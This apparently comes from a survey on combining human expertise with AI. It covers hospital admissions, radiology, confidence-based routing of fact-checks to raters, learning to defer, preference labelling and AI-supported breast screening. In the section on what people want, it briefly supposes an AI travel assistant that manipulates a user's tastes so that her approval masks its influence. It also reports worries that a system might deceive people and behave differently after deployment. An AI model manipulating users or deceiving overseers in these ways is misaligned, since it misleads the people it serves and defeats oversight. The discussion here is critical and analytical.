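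Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A physician decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, turns nine recorded facts, such as pulse and haemoglobin level, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient had a bad outcome, meaning they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

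| Who is admitted | Share of all patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score made more correct decisions than the physicians at each of these thresholds, but the physicians still passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. It would have left the number of errors unchanged in the other 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Without private knowledge, the 42 and the 2 should have been about equal. A physician might, for example, have asked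 whether the patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The score doesn't include them, and the patient's record may not mention them.

The result applies only to algorithms limited to those nine inputs. An AI system that could read the physician's notes or listen to the conversation might also learn about the blood thinners. Admitting a patient may also have affected the outcome, since a patient in hospital is more likely to receive the urgent treatment that counts as a bad outcome. Alur and colleagues consider this a limited problem because a different specialist usually decided on treatment and they could see which patients came back.

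Exact matches are rare in richer data such as X-ray images, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that no algorithm in a chosen class can usefully tell apart. Within such a group, the covariance between any such algorithm's prediction and the outcome (how far the two rise and fall together) is at most a small number α. They prove that a simple formula based on the expert's judgement then has a lower mean squared error than any algorithm in the class, by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α, where Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the expert's judgement. If the expert's judgement is unrelated to the outcome within the group, the formula ignores it.

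Human judgement can add real information and still barely improve predictions. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the bleeding patients and divided them into seven groups that no shallow decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions about the data) could split further. The physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within the groups. But among 724 patients held out for testing, adding those decisions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians' judgement helped most in one group. A policy that consulted physicians only for that group would automate 86% of decisions and reduce the share of low-risk patients admitted from 77% to 54%. It would catch 97.4% of the patients with a bad outcome, below the 99% expected under clinical guidelines.

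### When people see the AI's prediction as well

In the hospital studies, a formula combined the physicians' judgement with the data. In practice, a person usually sees the AI system's prediction and then combines it with her own judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. In some conditions they also saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), the predictions of an AI model, or both. The model had learned from X-rays alone. Some radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI's predictions, at least two weeks apart. The researchers compared every reading with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

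Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists they studied. They measured accuracy by how well each ranked patients with a condition above those without it, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85. A statistical formula that made the best use of both the AI's prediction and a radiologist's reading scored 0.88, so the radiologists knew something useful that the AI's prediction did not include. Seeing the clinical history also brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the experts' verdicts.

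Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy, with or without the clinical history. Their estimates moved 18% closer to the predictions, so they hadn't ignored them. Their accuracy rose when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that an AI's prediction never makes someone who combines information perfectly less accurate, and that it helps her less the more it overlaps with what she already knows. This is the previous section's theorem about free information, except that the human now receives the advice. If people do worse with the AI's help, the cause must be how they use the prediction.

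Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' reasoning with a formula for the odds that a condition is present:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from her own reading).

A radiologist who reasons perfectly sets b and d to 1 and counts only the evidence from the AI that her own reading hasn't already taken into account. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight, so b was smaller than d. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

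Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1. On its own, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4. If the AI relied on the same shadow, its prediction adds no information, and the odds should stay at 4 to 1. If it noticed something she missed, the odds should rise to 16 to 1. If she doesn't find out which is the case and gives the prediction half weight, doubling the odds instead of quadrupling them, she arrives at 8 to 1 both times. That is too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second.

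The researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help.

The experiment probably favours the clinical history somewhat, because the experts who set the standard had also seen that history, but the results held under several other ways of setting the standard. The AI model is old, published in 2019, but a newer one would not by itself end the habit of counting the same evidence twice. The radiologists' advantage in information is less likely to last. Developers leave clinical histories out of training data mainly because privacy law requires someone to check the text by hand, an obstacle they could overcome. A physician's advantage lasts longer where nobody has recorded the information.

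### Different mistakes from the same data

A person who has no extra information can still be useful if she makes different mistakes from the AI system. Suppose the AI is right in 88% of cases and the person in 75%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.12 × 0.25 = 3% of cases, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 97% of the time. If the person makes every mistake the AI makes, plus others, the best possible result is the AI's 88%.

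| | Both wrong | Only the AI wrong | Only the person wrong | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She shares every AI error | 12% | 0% | 13% | 88% |
| Independent errors | 3% | 9% | 22% | 97% |
| No errors in common | 0% | 12% | 25% | 100% |

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* defines the *opportunity* as the share of cases in which only the AI is wrong, and the *risk* as the share in which only the person is wrong. The opportunity equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Help from an AI can make a person more accurate overall and still reduce the opportunity. For example, a person who raised her accuracy from 75% to 88% by copying the AI's answers could no longer correct any of its errors.

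The person also has fewer errors to correct as the AI improves. If the system's accuracy rises to 98% and she is still right in three quarters of the cases it gets wrong, she can correct 1.5% of all cases instead of 9%. She would still be wrong in about a quarter of the cases it gets right.

These percentages can overstate what people know. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss is right in half of the cases the AI gets wrong, and its errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 88% of the time, combining it with the coin would appear to allow up to 94% accuracy, but nobody can reach that because nothing indicates when the coin is right. A coin would fail Alur and colleagues' test. Independent errors are therefore useful only if people's judgement contains information about the answer and somebody can tell when to rely on it.

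The X-ray study in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* shows both the opportunity and the difficulty of using what people know. Three radiologists and eight leading algorithms examined 500 chest X-rays for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Neither side had any other information about the patients, and overall they performed about equally well. All eight algorithms reported the condition in 148 of the patients, nearly 30%. By majority vote, five other radiologists judged that 106 of these patients had it and 42 didn't (the published rates imply these counts). The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but also cleared 17 of the 106 who had the condition.

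Replacing the algorithms' verdict with hers would reduce the number of errors only from 42 to 41. A hospital could make better use of her disagreement by using it to decide which of these patients need another test. When she reported the condition, the patient had it 79% of the time, compared with 49% when she reported that it was absent. However, other radiologists supplied the correct answers, so if radiologists share a habit that the algorithms lack, it would count as knowledge here even when it led to a wrong diagnosis.

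Current language models may share more of people's errors, since they learn from what people have written. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compares human and language-model forecasts on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and on a collection of social-science studies. By its criterion, combining the two forecasts reliably helps when their errors tend to go in opposite directions. In both sets, the errors tended to go in the same direction, strongly so on ForecastBench. The researchers tried to change this by instructing the model, for example, to predict and correct human errors, argue against the human's reasoning, or rely on other information. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task made the correlation between errors negative. They conclude that developers would have to train models for this purpose.

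Combining forecasts can sometimes help under a weaker condition. If neither forecaster is biased and the typical size of each one's errors is known, the best weighted average of their forecasts is more accurate than the better forecast alone whenever the correlation between their errors is lower than the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. For a person whose typical error is twice the model's, the correlation must be below 0.5. The larger her typical error is relative to the model's, the lower the correlation must be for her forecast to help.

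### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*), the largest summary of experiments on this question, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and both together. The differences are given as Hedges' g, which is in units of the results' standard deviation. On average, the combinations performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but much better than people alone (g = 0.64). An employer who compares assisted workers only with unassisted ones could therefore see a large improvement and miss that the AI alone would have done better.

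The outcome depended mostly on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). There were losses on tasks in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and gains on tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

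One experiment in the collection used the same method and interface for several tasks. People working alone detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. If errors were independent, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so together they could have done better on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The reviews may also be a case like the coin, since 55% is barely better than guessing.

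These results do not show that people have nothing to add wherever AI is stronger. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person received the AI's suggestion and made the final decision, so the results mainly measure how well people use advice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each partner in advance, and their average effect was positive but far too uncertain to support a conclusion. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and all predate the current generation of models. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such experiments give people too little opportunity to learn how to work with the AI. More practice might reduce the losses, but it could not create an opportunity for gains where people and the AI make the same mistakes.

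### What people want

The bleeding patients also show that people can supply information medical records can't, such as how much worse it is to miss a bleed than to admit someone unnecessarily. Of every 100 patients, about 42 had a bad outcome. The physicians sent home fewer than one of these 42 and admitted about 44 people who didn't need it. A rule of admitting patients with a score above 7 would miss about 11 and admit 9 unnecessarily. The rule makes more correct decisions, but counting correct decisions treats both errors as equally bad. If one missed patient is as bad as ten unnecessary admissions, the physicians do far better than this rule and about as well as one with a threshold of 2.

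Someone has to decide how many unnecessary admissions are acceptable to avoid missing one patient, but not separately for each patient. Experts made this judgement once, when they set the 99% figure in the clinical guidelines, and it now applies to every case.

Google DeepMind researchers, including some of Jain's co-authors, go further and argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values. They accept that someone in a hurry may misjudge her own values or express them badly, but they mean that people are the authority on what human values are. A value is a human value only if people hold it, so if nobody would endorse an AI system's action even after careful thought, that action isn't in line with human values, whatever a model predicted.

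They would therefore help people to judge well rather than just collect quick ratings. To write a constitution for an AI system, for example, selected people could debate a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into draft principles and show how it would apply them. People's objections to the draft could reveal values or exceptions they had not mentioned. The AI could also point out contradictions between their answers for them to resolve.

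One objection is that this argument establishes what an AI system's predictions must match, but not how often the system must ask people. It may need people only to check its predictions occasionally.

Disagreement between people can make a model seem to understand them better than it does. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. Two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. The model scores higher than a typical person, although it has learned only which answer is more popular. It also never gives the answer the minority prefers. Whether that is acceptable depends on the question and can't be determined from agreement rates.

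A critic of the DeepMind argument also doubts that careful procedures will make people's judgements more accurate. People's conclusions depend on how a question is framed and what they happen to have read, and some people might see their snap judgements as an important part of who they are. The critic would rather have AI systems learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. The DeepMind researchers reply that people would still have to confirm that a system had learned such an account.

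The most serious difficulty is that an AI system can influence what people want. If a travel assistant praises an early flight, the traveller may accept it more because of the praise than because it suits her needs. Over months, the assistant's recommendations could change her tastes to match its predictions. If her later approval counted as proof that the assistant had served her well, successful manipulation would always look like good service. Judgements that people made before the system could influence them are therefore better evidence.

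The critic favours relying on predicted human judgements because a real committee is easier to manipulate than a calculation inside the system. The DeepMind researchers answer that a system that can predict people perfectly might also learn to deceive them, and might behave differently after deployment than in training. Both dangers are real, and prediction protects people from manipulation only if the system reports its predictions honestly, which somebody outside the system has to check.

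### Choosing the next step in research

Some human judgements combine all three kinds of knowledge. A researcher choosing the next experiment may remember an earlier failure that nobody wrote down, notice a pattern that an AI model misses, and have a view on which results matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of how well its AI model Claude chooses the next step in research. The company took 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better.

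Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. The test used only moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so Anthropic warns that it isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and AI judgement. It is better evidence of progress between models, since they all faced the same moments.

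The company also tested 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, mainly to see whether the judge was biased, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure also holds for Mythos Preview, the model would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers were taking a detour at more than about 68% of the moments compared (where the average of 64% and 20%, weighted by how often each kind of moment occurs, reaches 50%). The test makes it less likely that the judge favours other Claude models, but it can't show whether the judge recognises a good research idea that the researcher never tried.

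Even a fair average would not show how much researchers add. The 129 moments show how often a model can improve on a researcher's poor choice. To measure the reverse, Anthropic would have to select moments when the model's step was poor and count how often the researcher had a better one. The company still regards choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end as human strengths.

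## Which cases should go to a person, and what should the person be shown?

When people can check only some of an AI system's decisions, a common rule is to let the system decide the cases where its confidence is fairly high and pass the rest to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces this idea to work by Chow in 1970. In its basic form, passing a case to a person carries a fixed penalty c, and a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1. The system should then decide a case only if its estimated probability of being right is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it passes a case to a person whenever its estimated chance of error is above 20%. A variant called selective classification instead limits the share of cases that the system may pass to a person, which suits an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers.

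### Learning to defer

A fixed cost assumes that people handle every case they receive equally well. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of an AI model that looks for melanoma and often misses the kind without pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence would send such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. It should also pass on more cases of illnesses the doctor knows well, including some it is fairly confident about.

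Madras and colleagues call their approach *learning to defer*. The system estimates how likely it is to be wrong about a case and how likely the person is to be wrong, and sends the case to the person if

(AI's chance of error − person's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of the person's time.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that if taking the person's time carries no penalty, a system makes the fewest errors by deferring whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI. The invented figures below compare the confidence rule, with c = 0.2, and learning to defer, which treats taking the doctor's time as 5% as bad as an error.

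| Case | AI's chance of error | Doctor's chance of error | Confidence rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 3% | 5% | AI decides | AI decides |
| Blurred photograph, but the doctor can examine the patient | 30% | 10% | Doctor decides | Doctor decides |
| Melanoma without pigment | 30% | 40% | Doctor decides | AI decides |
| Illness the doctor knows well | 15% | 4% | AI decides | Doctor decides |

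The rule accounts for the volume limit through the value it places on reviewers' time. If more cases qualify than the reviewers can handle, the organisation can raise that value until few enough qualify, which keeps the cases where a person helps most. The rule accounts for the difficulty limit through the person's chance of error, so the doctor shouldn't decide about the melanoma without pigment even if she has the whole day free.

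To learn the rule, Mozannar and Sontag need past cases that include the data, the correct answer and the expert's answer. They add "defer" to the answers the AI can give. Training rewards the AI for choosing the correct answer and, on cases the expert got right, also for choosing "defer". Suppose that for a certain kind of case the most likely answer is right 60% of the time and the expert is right 70% of the time. A perfectly trained system would score that answer 0.6/1.7, or about 0.35, and "defer" 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41, so it would defer.

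A simpler method is to train the AI first, estimate its confidence and the expert's separately, and compare the two. This works if the AI model is flexible enough, but it can fail with a limited one. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the cases fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger group, and the AI can only separate answers with a straight line. An AI trained on all the cases fits one line to both groups and does badly on each. It would do better to learn only the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. But the expert then decides at least half of all cases, so this division makes sense only where expert time is plentiful.

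Later researchers have refined the method. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) proposes new training objectives, because the original one can fail to find a perfect division of labour even when a limited model could represent it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives each expert a separate fee, and the system picks the expert with the lowest expected error plus fee. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), an expert can be a person or another AI model. The system would then send an uncertain case to a person instead of a stronger AI model only when the person's advantage was worth the higher fee.

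The comparison also matters for fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients and the AI's are less biased, Madras and colleagues would have the AI send the doctor fewer of that group's cases. They simulated part of the human decision-making in their experiments because data on real decisions are hard to obtain. They also treat the person's ability as fixed, although people learn with practice and react to what the AI shows them.

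### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

Jain and colleagues tested confidence-based routing with human raters at Google DeepMind. Their AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a search tool, judged 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded attempts in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of these remaining attempts that agreed with that verdict, so a split of 20 to 13 would give a confidence of 0.61.

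The AI matched the reference verdicts on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters without its help matched them on 75.1%, and a majority vote of the raters on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, still below the AI.) The researchers then let people decide the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Combined accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% in a later round where raters also saw evidence the AI had found.

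The published percentages make it possible to rebuild these totals from the two groups of sentences:

| | AI alone | People decide the uncertain sentences | People decide them with evidence | People decide them and never err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 280 uncertain sentences | 169 | 200 | 237 | 280 |
| Correct among the other 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| Correct among all 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) | 1,750 (91.2%) | 1,793 (93.5%) |

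(The third total differs from the published 91.3% because of rounding.) People decided 280 of the sentences, or 14.6%. In the first round, each sentence received about 5.5 ratings, at 25 ratings an hour, so these 280 took about 61 hours. The result was 31 more correct verdicts than the AI alone produced, or about one for every two hours of rating. Rating all the sentences took almost seven times as long, and replacing every AI verdict with the human majority would have made the results worse.

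This rule doesn't estimate how likely people are to be wrong about a particular sentence. It worked because human accuracy fell less steeply than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. If those sentences had been equally hard for people, passing them to a person would not have improved accuracy.

The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 for giving some of the best results on the same 1,918 sentences they used to measure the gain. A fair test would choose the threshold on one set of sentences and measure the gain on another. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62. That threshold also worked in a later round with new human ratings, but the sentences and the AI's confidence scores were the same.

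### Mistakes the AI is confident about

The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, but only 111 of these were among the 280 that people decided. No person saw the other 125, because confidence-based routing misses errors that the AI makes confidently. Better reviewers cannot fix this. Even if people had made no mistakes on their share, total accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. With the evidence-assisted raters, about three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences no person had seen.

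Sending people more sentences wouldn't have solved the problem. On the sentences where the AI was confident, it made 125 errors, about one for every 12 correct verdicts. The human majority would have made between 210 and 290 errors on the same sentences, depending on which of its two published accuracy figures is correct. People would have corrected some of the AI's mistakes but replaced many more of its correct verdicts with wrong ones.

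Such errors are hard to find because the confidence measure records how consistently the AI reaches the same verdict. Consistency is a good sign of accuracy when mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. But if every search leads to the same misleading web page, the AI may give the same wrong verdict 33 times and get a high confidence score. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because a system that is right in 92% of its high-confidence cases can be well calibrated even though its scores don't show which 8% are wrong.

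A company could have experts check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts. This would show how often those verdicts are wrong, but it would catch only the errors in the sample. The experts would also have to be more accurate than the AI.

Some of the 125 may not be AI errors. Each reference verdict was the majority vote of three specially trained raters. If 2% of the verdicts on the confident sentences were wrong, the AI could have been right in up to 33 of the 125 cases. Jain and colleagues checked some of the reference verdicts by hand and found them very accurate. But, as in the collapsed-lung study, any mistake that the trained raters shared with ordinary raters would count in favour of the human side.

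### What the person should see

A person who receives an uncertain case could be shown the case alone or with some of the AI's work. In the off-switch example with the two operating systems, a bare question led to worse decisions than one that included the assistant's relevant information. But more information isn't always better. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing an AI's prediction.

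Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output: the search results, selected quotations from web pages (which the paper calls evidence), the AI's reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. One of the nine saw a debate, with one argument for each verdict. The AI's material came with warnings that it could be misleading.

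In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) explained that a form of help may raise raters' overall accuracy while making them worse on the cases the AI gets wrong. The researchers therefore also scored raters separately on sentences where the AI's verdict was right and where it was wrong. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for five of the ten conditions.

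| What the rater saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

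(The paper's other figures imply the 45%.) Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It improved raters' results when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Verdicts with the reasoning behind them helped much more when the AI was right, but led raters to abandon correct judgements when it was wrong. Following wrong AI advice when one's own judgement would have been better is called *over-reliance*. Adding the AI's confidence to the full output didn't prevent it, and raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score without reasoning also over-relied on the AI. A verdict on its own lowered accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, but the drop fell just short of statistical significance.

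Routing changes which kind of help is best. A rater who copied every AI verdict would have scored about 92% on the sentences the AI was sure about, but only 60.5% on the uncertain ones, which is worse than working alone. Showing verdicts can therefore look useful in a test on all cases but cause harm once the system has removed the easy ones. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people received advice and made the final decision without such routing beforehand.

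Evidence probably helps because it gives the rater something to judge for herself. With a quotation from a medical website, she can see what the AI found without being told what to conclude. She can also tell whether the information is new to her, unlike a radiologist who sees only a probability. The researchers counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, but the evidence it found may still have been useful in those cases.

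The benefit of showing people evidence needs confirmation. The researchers compared nine forms of help with no help, and the result for evidence had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be roughly one in five. The finding that people over-rely on verdicts with reasoning is much firmer, with p-values below 0.001.

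Paying people for accuracy didn't stop them from relying too much on the AI. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. With the bonus, raters who had no AI help did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%), but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still repeated its mistakes, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

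All nine forms of help also made people slower. Raters took longest when they saw only the search results, perhaps because they read the results more carefully. Showing raters evidence therefore uses up some of the time that routing saves.

### What changed with practice

The 91.3% result came from an additional round in which raters saw search results and evidence. People from all the earlier rounds could take part, so some had already practised. The majority vote in this round was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority in the first round. In the ten-condition experiment, evidence had raised individual accuracy by only six percentage points. Practice may explain part of the larger difference between the two rounds.

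A later round supports this explanation. Individual raters without help scored 74.1% on the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the ten-condition experiment. When their majority vote decided these sentences, the overall score was 90.3%. With evidence, it was 90.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Raters could now achieve most of the gain that had seemed to come from evidence without seeing any.

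Individual raters who saw the AI's full output, including its evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now did worse than those who saw none of it. They scored 70.0% on the uncertain sentences, four points lower. Raters were more often right on their own, so the AI could lead them to change more correct answers. Giving different kinds of help at different levels of AI confidence did no better than using one kind throughout.

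A routing rule therefore goes out of date even if the AI stays the same. Jain and colleagues call the benefit of combining people and AI "a moving target". An organisation would have to keep collecting reference verdicts and measuring how well its reviewers do with and without help, which takes some of the time that routing was meant to save.

### Choosing which training labels people provide

Developers can divide the work of rating answers for training in a similar way. In *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025), people label selected comparisons between two answers, an AI model labels the rest, and developers train the new model on both sets of labels. A single wrong label does not reach a user directly, as a wrong verdict might. The labels matter for their effect on the new model's performance, so the best comparisons to give people are those where human labels most improve the training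 data.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on this approach for a model that should serve people with different preferences. A small AI model predicts from each person's profile which of two answers they would prefer. Three larger models make the same prediction, and the method uses their average as a stand-in for the truth. If p is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first answer and m is the larger models' average, the expected error of the small model's label is

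m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p².

If both p and m are 0.5, this equals 0.25. If both are 0.9, it is 0.09. If the small model gives 0.9 and the larger ones average 0.3, it rises to 0.57. A human label is therefore most valuable where the small model is confident and the larger ones disagree with it. A rule based on the small model's confidence would miss these cases. Errors that all the models share still go undetected.

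The method can also give extra weight to a chosen group, such as an application's main users, and to people whose preferences the AI labels represent poorly. With the stronger of the two settings in the main experiments, a human label that removes a given amount of error counts about 1.6 times as much for someone whose labels score 0.7 for accuracy as for someone whose labels score 0.8. Choosing labels only to raise average accuracy could leave a small group badly represented, because improving its labels might always do less for the average than improving someone else's.

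With this setting, human labels for 20% of the comparisons achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement from labelling all of them. The resulting models predicted preferences better than models trained on the same number of labels chosen at random or by the small model's uncertainty. However, these training experiments used synthetic preferences, so they don't show what would happen with real people, who may be inconsistent or careless.

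Some labels are so likely to be wrong that nobody needs to check them. *RLTHF* (2025) sends people comparisons from the range where the AI's labels look least reliable, except those with the worst labels. Those labels tend to be backwards, so the method reverses them. People therefore get the comparisons where the right answer is in doubt. This agrees with the flight example, in which asking the traveller was most valuable when acting and doing nothing looked equally good.

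### A second reader in breast screening

The MASAI trial tested routing on a medical task with much higher stakes. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) in Sweden's screening programme, and Lund University notes that such specialists are in short supply. In the trial, an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

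The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the results on cancers found and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

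| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. Interval cancers were 12% less frequent with AI support, but that difference could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper end of the interval is just below that. The trial therefore shows that screening could take far less of radiologists' time without a large rise in interval cancers.

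AI-supported screening found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but only about two fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers would also raise the share of cancers found at screening, so the increase in that share from 73.8% to 80.5% does not show whether the extra cancers would have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes a favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers found.

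At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, whereas nobody checked the confident verdicts in the DeepMind routing. A low AI score removed only the second reader, so a single radiologist could still notice a cancer that the AI had missed. Keeping one reader is safer, but it means the AI can save at most half of the readings, however good it becomes.

The AI's score still determined which women's mammograms got a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version of the AI used in MASAI on past mammograms. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of those that appeared later as interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at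 screening but did no better on interval cancers.

MASAI changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so its results cannot show how much each change contributed. The marks may have helped radiologists find cancers, but they may also have drawn attention away from unmarked areas. Sánchez describes smaller studies in which readers became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

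Another option is to keep the AI's judgement separate from the radiologists'. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This can catch cancers that both radiologists missed, and the AI cannot influence their first reading. It saves them no reading time, since both still read every image.

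## How far can a small number of human judgements be stretched?

Routing saves time by choosing which cases people see, but a radiologist's judgement about one mammogram still applies only to that mammogram. Developers who train and test AI models can get more out of each judgement, because they can train a model on the judgements and use it to score answers that nobody reads. How much time this saves depends on how closely the model's scores match the judgements people would have made.

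### Turning comparisons into a score

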